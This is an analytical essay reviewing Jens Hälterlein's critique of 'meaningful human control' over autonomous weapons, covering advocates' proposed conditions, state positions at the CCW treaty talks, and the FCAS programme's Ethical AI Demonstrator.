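# Jens Hälterlein's critique of meaningful human control over autonomous weapons

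## The case for meaningful human control

Jens Hälterlein is a sociologist of security technology at Paderborn University. He belongs to MEHUCO, a research network on "meaningful human control" of weapons that the German research ministry funded from April 2022 to March 2026. The university's project page, *Meaningful Human Control*, lists him as an associated member and the media sociologist Jutta Weber as principal investigator. Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep more than nominal control over attacks. It is the standard that advocates most often propose for autonomous weapons, and they have worked it out in some detail. In *"Meaningful Human Control" and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, Hälterlein and Weber (2024) argue that the standard rests on a mistaken picture of humans and machines as separate agents, and they conclude that nobody can have this kind of control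 over autonomous weapons.

### Autonomous weapons and the fears about them

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*. The definition does not require a minimum level of intelligence, so some weapons already in service meet or nearly meet it. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, for instance, can fire by itself when a ship is under attack.

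The British defence ministry preferred a far stricter definition of autonomy. Its 2017 doctrine required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Under that definition, autonomous weapons belong to an indefinite future, which leaves little to regulate now. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) point out in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* that a House of Lords committee found the ministry out of step with everyone else.

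The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini sort the worries about AWS into three arguments. The first concerns unlawful attacks. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, obliges attackers to tell military targets from civilians (distinction), to refrain from attacking when the expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain (proportionality), and to take feasible precautions. In *Losing control of our humanity*, Sharkey and Brehm (2014) doubted that machines could meet these obligations. Target recognition systems at the time could identify a tank by its shape on a desert plain, but among trees they struggled to tell a tank from a truck. Thermal imaging would hardly distinguish a tank from a school bus. Weapons that home in on radar attack on the assumption that the emitter is an anti-aircraft installation.

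Image recognition has improved a great deal in the twelve years since that inventory, but half of the argument never depended on it. A machine that labels every object correctly still has not assessed whether an object is a lawful target at that moment, or whether the attack as a whole is permissible. Those judgements depend on the context of each case. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that learning systems can make bizarre and possibly catastrophic mistakes that a human operator would easily notice. Researchers have provoked such mistakes many times with inputs designed to fool the system.

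Another worry is that no one may be criminally responsible for an attack by an AWS, even one that looks exactly like a war crime. Suppose an AWS destroys a bus full of civilians. If a soldier had picked the target, a prosecutor could ask what the soldier knew and intended. With an AWS, the commander, the overseer, the manufacturer, the programmers and the officials who reviewed the weapon can each argue that they played a limited role and that the system was too complex for them to foresee the attack. International criminal law requires a mental element such as intent or knowledge, which all of them may have lacked.

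Both of these arguments would weaken if the machines became accurate and predictable enough, but the argument from human dignity would not. It holds that decisions over a person's life, body and property belong to human beings, who can understand what they are deciding, and that handing these decisions to a device wrongs the victim even when the device picks the right target. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the International Committee of the Red Cross said that human control must remain, both to secure compliance with the law and to satisfy ethical concerns.

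### From a phrase to a list of conditions

The British disarmament organisation Article 36 put the phrase "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate. From 2013 it circulated papers arguing that international law should require such control over individual attacks. Project Ploughshares, in *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* (2024), credits the organisation's director, Richard Moyes, with coining the term, though Amoroso and Tamburrini found an earlier use in an article on robotic warfare from 2001–02. They also give three reasons why the phrase became popular. Diplomats without technical training can understand it. It is vague enough for opposed parties to discuss, though several governments preferred their own wording. It also lets them discuss how much control people should have without first settling where automation ends and autonomy begins.

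Vagueness has a price, and Moyes and the political scientist Heather Roff set out to supply some content. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, wrote for delegates at the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum where states have negotiated on these weapons. They start from two premises. Hardly anyone accepts a machine that applies force with no human control whatever. And a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding what is going on, does not control anything in a substantive sense. The word "meaningful" marks the space between the two, which negotiators still have to fill. Roff and Moyes propose that human control grows with the following:

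- The technology is predictable within known limits. Since behaviour also depends on the surroundings, a weapon needs guidance and constraints on where commanders may use it.
- It is reliable, and when it does break it degrades gracefully. Roff and Moyes take it as certain that every tool breaks sooner or later.
- It is transparent: an operator can query the system about its goals and about the reasoning behind an action, through an interface that suits a working user and not an ideal one in a laboratory.
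- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, about the technology, and about the context in which it will operate.
- A person starts the process while the information is still relevant, and there is a capacity to intervene in time. "Timely" may mean picoseconds or days. For systems faster than any human, Roff and Moyes allow another system or process to do the intervening.
- Identifiable people answer for what happens, to a known standard. This locates blame afterwards, and it also shapes conduct beforehand, because people who expect consequences take more care. The organisations that produce the system should feel it too.

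All of these come in degrees, and Roff and Moyes acknowledge that the point at which they suffice is a political choice. They say a commander is less able to foresee what a weapon will do when it is less predictable, its environment is more complex, or it operates over a wider area or for a longer time. Control also depends on design and training before the weapon is fired, and on accountability afterwards.

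Roff and Moyes's firmest demand is that humans control each individual attack. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions places duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Roff and Moyes infer that the drafters wanted human judgement at the tactical level. On this reading, a general's approval of a campaign is not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to.

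Nobody has fixed how large an attack may be. One attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and a military could stretch the word until a week of roaming strikes counted as one attack. Roff and Moyes anticipate this, which is why they think a promise to "comply with the law" is too weak and want the control requirement to keep the word from being stretched. That sounds circular, since the requirement applies to each attack and is also supposed to limit what an attack is. Their condition about information can resolve this, because it makes an attack too broad once the commander can no longer know the setting well enough to predict the outcome.

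### Sharkey's five levels

Whereas Roff and Moyes describe the whole apparatus around a weapon, Noel Sharkey starts with the operator's thinking. Sharkey is an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at Sheffield and chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). In *Staying in the loop*, Sharkey (2016) reframed autonomy as a question of levels of human supervision. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) listed the levels and assessed each one.

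The case for meaningful human control begins with psychology. People reason in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Deliberate reasoning needs attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it. People then fall back on automatic reasoning, which suits tasks like tennis better than choosing targets. When they reason this way, they settle ambiguity at once and suppress doubt. They invent causes and intentions, so they may mistake men loading rakes onto a truck for men loading rifles. They tend to believe whatever a person or computer has just suggested. They also fail to consider what evidence is missing. For example, a man firing a rifle looks hostile to an observer who has not noticed the wolf among his goats. Sharkey judges any weapon interface by whether it leaves operators room for deliberate reasoning.

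| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about the target, then starts the attack | Ideal |
| 2 | The program offers a list of targets and a human chooses | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | The program picks a target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program picks a target and a human has a short time to veto | Unacceptable |
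| 5 | The program picks a target and attacks alone | Unacceptable |

Sharkey considers five conditions necessary for meaningful control, and level 1 meets them all. The commander or operator is fully aware of the target area at the time of the attack, can notice and react to changes since the planning stage, takes an active mental part in the attack, has enough time to weigh the target and the likely incidental harm, and can quickly suspend or abort. Level 2 can also meet these conditions, but only if the operator has enough time and is not distracted. Sharkey is wary of ranked lists because a hurried operator will tend to choose the target at the top.

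Sharkey's rejection of level 3 is surprising, because at that level a human has to approve every strike, which is what many people mean by a human "in the loop". He objects because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. When the screen shows a single proposal, operators come to trust it and stop looking for contrary evidence. He cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators working at level 3 became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. This is one study of one task, and it does not show that people do better without the computer overall, but Sharkey's objection does not depend on that. The human is there to catch the machine's errors, and the operators did badly when the machine was wrong.

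At level 4, the attack goes ahead unless somebody stops it, whereas humanitarian law presumes that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. The short time for stopping the attack also brings out every weakness of automatic reasoning. Sharkey gives the example of Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that hit two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war, one British and one American, and killed three airmen. Level 5 fails by definition, since no human takes part in selecting the target or in the attack.

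Speaking for ICRAC at the UN talks, Sharkey said that there is strictly speaking no meaningful human control *of* autonomous weapons, because a weapon under such control is no longer autonomous. In the same statement, ICRAC (2018) asked for control by design as well as in use, meaning that engineers should make weapons that cannot operate without it.

### Different rules for different weapons

In their report for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini adopt Sharkey's levels of human control but not his single verdict for all weapons. They derive a role for the human from each of the three fears. To prevent unlawful attacks, the human must act as a fail-safe, stepping in before a malfunction or misjudgement becomes a breach of the law. To avoid a gap in responsibility, the human must play a large enough part in the decision for a court to attach blame to it. To protect dignity, the human must be the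 moral agent who decides about life, limb and property. Control is meaningful, rather than perfunctory, only when the human fills all three roles.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject every uniform formula because the amount of supervision the roles demand varies with the case. They find the Dutch government's proposal, in which commanders exercise control when they plan an operation, too lax. Such control may be enough when the target is a bunker already marked on a map, but it does little about targets that turn up later, and a weapon released among civilians would then operate without restraint. A ban on all autonomy would be too strict, because it would also prohibit systems that few people find troubling, such as defences against incoming rockets.

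They propose if-then rules instead. The "if" part states what the weapon's mission is, where it will operate and how it works; the "then" part states the level of control. By default the law would demand level 1 or 2, and states could agree on exceptions:

- Level 3 may suffice for targets that humans already chose at the planning stage, or in a well-structured setting where a human confirms that no civilians are present.
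- Level 4 may suffice for defending occupied sites or vehicles against incoming fire.
- Level 5 is never compatible with meaningful control.

Features that make a weapon harder to predict, such as long loitering, swarming or learned decision-making, strengthen the case for higher levels of human control. Even at the right level, the human needs training in the system's limits, understandable information about how it processes data, and an explanation of why it suggests a given target.

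A warship's automatic anti-missile gun detects, evaluates and responds to a threat within seconds, and Sharkey and Brehm observe that operators of such systems can do little except switch them on and off. On Sharkey's scale this is level 4 at best. His 2018 guidelines make no exception for it, although he and Brehm had noted that such systems intercept inanimate objects and had so far been placed away from civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini would permit it at level 4, which they describe more generously, as supervision by a human who can override the machine, without Sharkey's mention of a restricted time. Their three roles for human control are fairly easy to fill here: the gun targets a missile, not a person, the officer who switched it on is accountable for it, and there is little on the open sea for a fail-safe to protect. But the exception depends on restricting where such systems are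 used, since Patriot, also an air and missile defence system, hit aircraft with crews on board.

The two schemes lead to the same result for a drone that circles over a town for hours, looking for military vehicles. Neither allows level 5 or a veto against a countdown. Sharkey rejects level 3 because of automation bias, and Amoroso and Tamburrini reject it because no one can confirm that a town is empty of civilians. That leaves level 1, or level 2 with time to think, in which the drone reports several vehicles and an operator studies the street, considers who may be inside or nearby, and remains free to reject them all. Roff and Moyes's standard also requires a new order for each new attack, since what the commander knew about a street in the morning may no longer be true by noon. The advocates accept that some vehicles will drive away in the meantime.

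## How states and the arms industry answered the demand

Armed forces have not adopted the advocates' conditions. Several have instead published principles of responsible AI, which are voluntary commitments about their own use of AI, for example that systems be explainable and reliable. In *Governing Autonomies*, a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Hälterlein (2025) lists a French strategy from 2019, American principles from 2020, NATO's from 2021, and the Dutch government's 2023 call for REAIM, an initiative on responsible military AI. He regards the principles as an unintended consequence of the work of critics who had asked for meaningful human control or a ban.

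He had sketched this idea earlier in a talk abstract, *ELSA zieht in den Krieg* ("ELSA goes to war"), published in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Wissenschaft für den Frieden* (2023). ELSA stands for ethical, legal and social aspects, a heading for the ethics work that accompanies technology projects. The abstract draws on the sociology of critique, which treats criticism as a social practice with effects of its own. Critics of a weapon show its makers which objections to answer. If the critics object that nobody will be responsible for an attack, the makers can promise a design in which somebody is, and the programme continues with a better justification. Hälterlein fears this will weaken the call for a ban, because a treaty may look unnecessary once softer rules exist.

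It is hard to tell how much of this the critics caused. Hälterlein says only that one can see the principles as a result of their criticism, and his abstract also contains a rival explanation, that ideas of trustworthy AI were moving from civilian policy into the military. That might have happened without any campaign against autonomous weapons. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), describes the French strategy as a plan for developing military AI quickly, with little detail on governance, which does not look much like a concession to critics. These doubts do not weaken Hälterlein's worry about what the principles do now, since an army can use ethical language to justify a weapon wherever the language came from.

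### What governments mean by control

Governments also answered the demand in the treaty talks, where nearly all of them accept that humans must keep some role. Mako compares the terms they use for that role.

| Government | Preferred wording | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| EU, joint position | Meaningful human control | Humans decide on lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable |
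| Germany | Human control at all times | The level depends on the weapon and the setting; control in design counts alongside control in use |
| France | Sufficient human control | Control can come from programming and from setting limits on the weapon's operation; its degree and timing vary |
| United Kingdom | Context-appropriate human involvement and judgement | No fixed threshold; existing law is adequate |
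| United States | Appropriate levels of human involvement and judgement | No fixed threshold; existing law is adequate |

These positions lead to different rules for the drone that circles over a town looking for military vehicles. Roff and Moyes would require a new human order for each attack. France would ban only "fully autonomous" weapons, meaning those completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Few commanders would want such a weapon. If officers have programmed the drone, limited its area and kept it under command, France could class it as "partially autonomous" and allow it, provided human control was sufficient. Under the British wording, the answer would depend on what someone judged appropriate in the context.

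Britain also says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. It defines them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility, so the statement excludes very little until somebody specifies what involvement is appropriate. Britain does add that the involvement must amount to meaningful human control, enough to satisfy the law and its own ethical principles. Mako counts the Netherlands and some Nordic, Baltic and eastern European NATO members among the other states that prefer flexible wording.

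Mako reports that the European Defence Fund makes meaningful human control over lethal decisions a legally binding condition of its funding, although the EU's AI Act excludes military systems. This condition is stricter than the voluntary commitments Hälterlein lists, but it applies only to recipients of the funding.

### The treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block any decision. In September 2025, France, Germany and 37 other states declared that the draft text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Britain did not join them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations to start by 2026, and states could agree to them at the review conference in Geneva in November 2026.

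Seven countries, among them Brazil and Austria, proposed that the conference do so, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). By the campaign's own tally, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument halfway through the week (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*); 128 countries have ratified the convention. The conference nevertheless ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

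Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced how the wording changed over the last days. The proposal had been to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening delegates had put its operative parts in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text on the screen was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", without specifying whether it would be legally binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

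States now have until 2028 to develop an instrument, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that its rules could be binding or optional. Løvold, of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text, but in Løvold's account of the final night, only Russia refused outright. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

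These events only partly support Hälterlein's fear. France and Germany endorsed REAIM and a separate political declaration on military AI but still called for negotiations in 2025, so voluntary principles did not stop them from seeking binding law. Russia's veto explains the failure in Geneva more directly. The principles may be more useful to governments that never wanted a treaty. Britain and the United States argue that existing law and national measures are enough, and they can cite a published set of principles as one such measure.

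### The Future Combat Air System

Hälterlein examines what responsible AI means in practice in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which Germany, France and Spain planned as the core of Europe's air forces from about 2040. FCAS is a network of existing weapons, such as the Eurofighter, and new ones. The main new parts were a crewed fighter, drones called remote carriers that would carry sensors or weapons alongside it, and a "combat cloud" to link everything.

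The plan would use AI to let the drones fly and act with some independence, and to run a cloud-based decision support system, which analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human operator. This system is meant to speed up the OODA loop, the military cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster can act before the other has adjusted.

In June 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, agreed to drop their joint fighter after months of deadlock between Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault, according to Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*. The two governments also wanted different aircraft. Merz said Germany did not need a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. Airbus then joined seven other German companies and a group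 of Spanish firms to pursue a new fighter, according to Singsit (2026), in *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse*.

Hälterlein's analysis remains relevant after the collapse because it concerns the software that would find and propose targets, and as of June 2026 officials still wanted to keep the network. Rinke's European source expected the combat cloud and other remaining systems to keep the FCAS name. In Space War's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*, a German official described the network as the "actual core" of FCAS, a nervous system connecting aircraft, drones and other components.

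In 2019, early in the project, Airbus Defence and Space and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute that works closely with the military, founded a working group on the responsible use of technology in FCAS. It includes the German defence and foreign ministries as well as academics, think tanks and church institutions. The group claims to discuss norms for the whole project, but up to the time of Hälterlein's chapter its members were all German. In its papers, the group almost never questions whether FCAS should contain autonomous weapons. It accepts a high degree of automation as necessary to be effective against faster opponents.

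The group's most detailed product is a white paper that Airbus engineers wrote in 2021. They assessed several possible uses of AI in FCAS using 131 questions that the European Commission's expert group had devised to check whether an AI system is trustworthy. They concluded that designers must define meaningful human control and build it in at key points, in a form that can vary with the mission and the rules of engagement. They also acknowledged a trade-off between human intervention and operational efficiency.

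In *Luftkampfsystem FCAS*, a study for a German anti-militarist institute, Marischka (2023) accepts that the group seriously wants to keep humans in decisions to kill, but doubts that it will prevail. France and Spain have little reason to accept a design that is slower than its competitors, and the group itself uses a very broad concept of human control and a very narrow one of autonomous weapons.

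### Koch's argument for more automation

The working group's leading thinker is Wolfgang Koch, a professor of computer science at Bonn and chief scientist at FKIE. Koch argues that properly designed automation gives people more control over a battle. If a dozen drones report at once on air-defence vehicles, decoys and civilian trucks scattered over a large area, an operator who has to sort the raw data by hand will fall behind and then decide based on whatever happened to be on the screen. Software that does the sorting leaves the operator free for the few decisions that need judgement. Sharkey's account of deliberate reasoning supports Koch, since such reasoning needs attention and too much data uses it up.

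Koch's other premise is that only a "somebody" can bear responsibility, because responsibility presupposes free will, and that a machine is always a "something". Koch describes AI systems as "cognitive and volitive tools" that decide nothing, however complex they become. Cognitive tools turn data into a picture of the situation, and volitive tools turn a human decision into the many commands that steer sensors, aircraft and weapons.

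Koch derives from this a standard he calls accountable responsibility, under which the design of the whole system must guarantee that a particular person is always responsible. Automated decisions can meet this standard if humans have set the rules in advance and the operator can tell whether those rules fit the situation. The machine must therefore make its results understandable, so that the operator can weigh a recommendation rather than confirm it on trust. Koch also wants machines to keep their users vigilant. He recognises that operators may obey the system uncritically or refuse to take responsibility, and that the underlying data will always contain errors.

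This is a better argument than the slogan that a human stays in the loop. Someone can also consistently favour both more automation and more control, because a person with better information and fewer routine tasks may well understand an attack better.

But the operator gains time to think only if the air force does not use the time saved to act faster, and speed is one of the purposes of FCAS. According to Marischka, members of the working group called it unrealistic to expect thirty seconds for a decision in the aircraft and thought three to five seconds more likely. Nobody can assess a target and the people around it in that time unless most of the thinking has already been done.

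Koch can answer that it has, when humans wrote the rules. The quality of the rules then matters a great deal. Marischka reports that participants in the group's discussions mentioned 70 or 80 per cent as examples of how certain the system might have to be about a target before an attack. Such a percentage expresses confidence that an object is, say, an air-defence vehicle, but the operator cannot tell from it who is standing next to the vehicle. As of late 2023, Marischka had also found no sign in the group's accessible papers that the system would estimate civilian casualties. Amoroso and Tamburrini's objection to control at the planning stage applies here too.

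### From control to character

Hälterlein reads accountable responsibility as a replacement for meaningful human control. Koch presents accountable responsibility as the more fundamental standard, but he takes meaningful human control to mean that the pilot takes part in every process or watches it constantly. Nobody could do that in FCAS, so the older standard looks unworkable and the new one practical. Hälterlein argues that under the new standard the criticism turns into its opposite, because more automation counts as more human control.

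Roff and Moyes did not require a pilot to watch everything, and their conditions already cover most of what Koch wants. The most important element Koch leaves out is their demand for human control over each attack. A system can be designed so that someone is always responsible, even if that person does little more than approve recommendations on a screen. The word "meaningful" was supposed to rule out such nominal control. Koch's requirement that operators understand the recommendations is meant to prevent it, so this safeguard depends heavily on whether they can.

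The displacement is also less complete than Hälterlein's account suggests. The Airbus engineers used the older term in 2021. That same year, a retired German combat pilot now at Airbus, whom Hälterlein quotes, promised "meaningful control throughout the mission cycle". Koch's formula dates from 2022. Hälterlein cautions that individual papers do not necessarily represent the whole group.

Hälterlein is more convincing when he shows that Koch relies on the soldier's character as well as on the machine to make accountable responsibility work. Koch's model is *Innere Führung*, the German army's leadership ethic since the 1950s, which commits soldiers to liberal moral standards and to protecting the democratic constitution. It is paired with *Auftragstaktik*, or mission command, under which a superior sets the goal and subordinates largely choose the means. Such an army needs people who act on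 their own judgement and know the limits of obedience. Wolf von Baudissin, one of the ethic's founders, argued in 1969 that highly technical warfare shifts responsibility to many lower ranks. Koch applies this argument to AI and calls for military training to cultivate a "digital ethos". This is an odd foundation for a three-country project, since only Germany has this tradition.

The technical side of the approach is ethics by design, in which engineers translate legal and ethical norms into technical standards and build an interface that encourages the operator to double-check. The working group uses a simulated targeting interface, the Ethical AI Demonstrator, to find out which design best encourages this. Koch suggests that the demonstrator could also be used to train operators.

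### Why Hälterlein calls this neoliberal

Hälterlein uses "neoliberal" in a sense that goes back to the philosopher Michel Foucault, for a way of governing people through their freedom, rather than in the everyday sense of free markets and privatisation. Such a government prefers to avoid direct commands. It can persuade individuals to treat a public problem as their own responsibility, as when it tells the unemployed to improve themselves and leaves the labour market alone. It can also arrange people's surroundings so that they are likely to behave as it wishes. Hälterlein's example is crime prevention that uses more patrols, more cameras and tougher penalties to make the risks of crime outweigh its rewards.

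Hälterlein finds two methods of encouraging responsible use in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS). *Innere Führung*, the German military's leadership doctrine, makes the soldier responsible for using the weapon well. The interface shapes the soldier's surroundings to make responsible choices likely. Neither method forbids any weapon or any use of one.

Hälterlein criticizes this by comparing it with civilian policy. The AI strategies of the EU and Germany rely on voluntary codes and ethics by design for most systems. High-risk systems need certification or official assessment, and those with very high risks may be restricted or banned. Neither strategy covers weapons. For machines that help to kill people, FCAS therefore uses the methods that civilian policy considers adequate only for low risks. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the law of armed conflict binds the users of FCAS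 anyway. But the advocates doubt that this law, written before such machines existed, adequately defines how much control a human must have.

The comparison would be just as strong without the word "neoliberal", but the label helps show that the soldier's training and the design of the screen are parts of one arrangement. It also draws attention to those overlooked when the focus is on the operator: the ministries that order the system, the companies that build it and the commanders who decide how fast it has to work.

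The neoliberal label is a poor explanation. On Hälterlein's own definition, neoliberal government spreads economic reasoning through society, and it is hard to find anything economic in an ethic that binds soldiers to a constitution. *Innere Führung* also dates from the 1950s, long before the policies usually called neoliberal. Finally, the label is too broad, because Roff and Moyes's demand for accountability and ICRAC's demand for control by design also work through individual responsibility and a designed environment, yet both belong to the case for binding rules.

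Calling an arrangement neoliberal does not show that it fails, either. If a well-trained soldier with a well-designed interface could really understand and judge each recommendation, Koch's standard would deliver much of what the advocates want, whatever its political origins. Hälterlein denies that the soldier could, and he uses the demonstrator's own screen as evidence.

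## Hälterlein's argument that such control cannot be had

### People and machines as one arrangement

Hälterlein's doubts about the operator rest on a view of technology that he and Weber take from the feminist scholars Lucy Suchman and Donna Haraway. Since the 1980s, these and other critics have argued that autonomy belongs to a human-machine assemblage, meaning the people, software, data and interfaces that together produce an action, rather than to a person or machine alone. Suchman, an anthropologist who worked for twenty years at a Xerox research centre, wrote that machines follow their users through a very small keyhole, because they register only the inputs their designers provided for. Users learn what the machine will accept and improvise around the rest, and software that learns from its users changes with them.

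Hälterlein and Weber read meaningful human control as assuming a human who stands apart from the weapon and commands it. In their view, there is no such separate human if the operator knows the target only through software that reflects choices other people made earlier. The same reasoning counts against the phrase "autonomous weapon". In his chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Hälterlein agrees with members of the FCAS working group who call that phrase misleading, since people take part at many stages before anyone presses a button. He then argues against Koch that machines take part in the human's decision at just as many stages, so the idea of a sovereign human decision-maker is equally misleading.

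This premise alone does not establish the conclusion. A pilot landing in fog depends entirely on instruments, yet hardly anyone would say that the pilot has lost control of the aircraft. People can produce an action together with machines and still control it, provided they can notice and correct errors. Hälterlein and Weber therefore also need the claim that people in a targeting system cannot do this.

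The premise is more useful for identifying whose work to examine. Talk of an autonomous machine, or of an operator in control, draws attention away from the engineers who design the system, the people who select its data and the technicians who maintain and update it. An update could change which trucks the software labels as missile launchers without changing how the operator's screen looks.

Hälterlein and Weber find this pattern already in American drone warfare. Some strikes targeted named people on a list; others, known as signature strikes, targeted people whose behaviour fit a pattern. In both cases, analysts combined surveillance data, data mining, facial recognition and live video, and a person who appeared to be a central node in a "terrorist" network became a target. Hälterlein and Weber say that this process produces suspects, because much of the context of a person's life is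 lost. A drone crew may watch its assigned target with great care and still be watching someone who was listed by mistake.

*Künstliche Intelligenz zwischen euphorischen Erwartungen und dystopischen Szenarien* (FIfF-Kommunikation, 2024) disputes the claim that such drone strikes were precise. It cites a 2014 Bureau of Investigative Journalism report, headlined with the finding that only 4 per cent of drone victims in Pakistan had been named as al-Qaeda members. The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a victim not named as a member was not necessarily a civilian. But it does suggest that outsiders could establish little about whom the strikes had killed.

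### Control over a swarm

Swarms make control harder because no single person steers them. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, uses "swarm" only for groups of robots that organise themselves. Each drone follows fairly simple rules about its neighbours and surroundings, no central computer directs the group, and the group's behaviour emerges from the drones' interactions. Even in a simulation, the same scenario can end very differently depending on the swarm's starting state.

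Many governments want a human "on the loop", who sets the mission and can abort it. Hälterlein argues that this cannot remove the risk of unintended attacks, since the operator cannot foresee what a drone swarm will do. Programming the drones in advance cannot remove that risk either, because a small change in their rules may alter the behaviour of the whole swarm.

Military engineers have responded by giving up detailed control. The commander sets the goal and the swarm works out how to reach it, as the German army expects of its soldiers under mission command. An American research programme called OFFSET, which planned swarms of up to 250 robots for small infantry units, used a playbook of tactics to translate the commander's intentions into instructions and to show the commander what the swarm was doing. The swarm can stray from its mission if the operator intervenes too little, but too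 much intervention destroys the adaptability that made swarms attractive or causes the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Hälterlein calls the result "more-than-human" control because the operator has become one node in a network.

Hälterlein does not want to abandon legal norms for swarms. He argues that the dangers multiply when people ask only whether the human has meaningful control or only whether the weapon is autonomous, because they then overlook the hybrid control in between. This differs from the claim he made with Weber in 2024 in that he now accepts that some control exists, but argues that it does not fit the individual responsibility that the law of war assumes.

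The point about foresight is persuasive for swarms that really organise themselves, but it does not depend on the theory of assemblages. Roff and Moyes would object to such a swarm simply because it fails their condition that a weapon be predictable.

### The demonstrator's screen

The Ethical AI Demonstrator (E-AID) is a simpler case, with one operator, one drone and a limited number of vehicles. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021), a set of slides for a meeting of the working group in Berlin, describes the scenario. A drone circles near the Swiss town of Affoltern am Albis, where the mission is to destroy an electricity substation guarded by Russian-made SA-22 air-defence vehicles. More SA-22s arrive during the exercise, while two military convoys pass through and distract from their movements. The operator must assess as many objects as possible before the enemy detects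 the drone and shoots it down. The exercise uses synthetic video.

Hälterlein and Weber examine one screenshot, which they describe as an aerial view with two vehicles, to which the software has assigned probabilities of 83 and 79 per cent. The slides' text lists four ratings, 70, 83, 62 and 65 per cent, so the 79 looks like a misreading and the screen probably shows more rated objects than they mention. A window enlarges the vehicle rated at 83 per cent and labels it an SA22. Red squares mark its "cannon" and "radar". Green ticks appear beside "RoE" (rules of engagement, which govern when soldiers may attack) and "SIGINT" (intelligence from intercepted signals). The operator can confirm or reject the target, or click "Review", "Investigate" or "Edit".

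In *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, Koch (2022) writes that the checks should let the operator enlarge the object, see which parts the software recognised, learn which sensor was decisive, and confirm that an attack would comply with the rules of engagement.

### Checking takes time

Hälterlein and Weber first object that an operator who runs most of the checks on most of the objects loses the speed that justified the automation. Skipping the checks means having to trust the system, and nothing suggests that it will make fewer errors than others.

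The exercise supports this argument. Its designers ask for as many assessments as possible in a limited time, so every extra check on one vehicle leaves less time for the next. The SA-22 adds to the pressure because, according to the slides, it can launch four to six seconds after acquiring a target. But the dilemma is too stark, because software that narrows a hundred vehicles down to twenty saves a great deal of work even if the operator examines all twenty carefully. Checking reduces the gain in speed by an amount that depends on how many objects the software selects and how long each check takes.

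### What the highlighted parts explain

A more fundamental problem is that a check does not tell the operator how the software reached its result. Red squares around a radar and a cannon do not show how the software identified these shapes as a radar and a cannon, or why it concluded that they belong to an SA-22 rather than another military vehicle. A full explanation would have to cover the data and the method of calculation. Hälterlein and Weber argue that most soldiers could not follow such an explanation, and even specialists cannot trace in detail the workings of the neural networks common in image recognition.

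This sets a higher standard than people apply to each other. A soldier who says "that's an SA-22, look at the cannon" has not explained how human vision works, but a comrade can look at the cannon and agree or disagree. The red squares can allow the same kind of check. According to the minutes from the FCAS Forum (2021), one participant at the Berlin meeting did not care how the engine worked as long as its behaviour was predictable.

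The defence works only when the operator can judge the enlarged picture independently, and the demonstrator's makers listed several reasons why that may be difficult. Crews may cover the weapons with tarpaulins, which would hide the parts that the squares are supposed to mark. Many civilian and friendly trucks look similar to the target, and some countries mount the SA-22 on German-made trucks. According to the minutes, the German air force had also confirmed that it would be "hopeless" to recognise the target in this scenario without AI. The speaker meant this as a reason for using the software, but an operator who could not have found the vehicle unaided may not be able to tell when the software has found the wrong one. The makers would have to test whether the enlarged image is enough to remedy this.

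Recognising the vehicle does not settle whether the attack is lawful either. At the meeting, the presenters conceded that their AI only classifies objects and that telling civilian from military targets is harder. Hälterlein and Weber add that this would be even harder if the targets were human combatants, who have no radar or cannon to identify them. Koch accepts that software cannot translate some legal principles, including proportionality, so a green tick beside "RoE" cannot show that anyone has weighed the harm to people nearby.

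### Where the threshold lies

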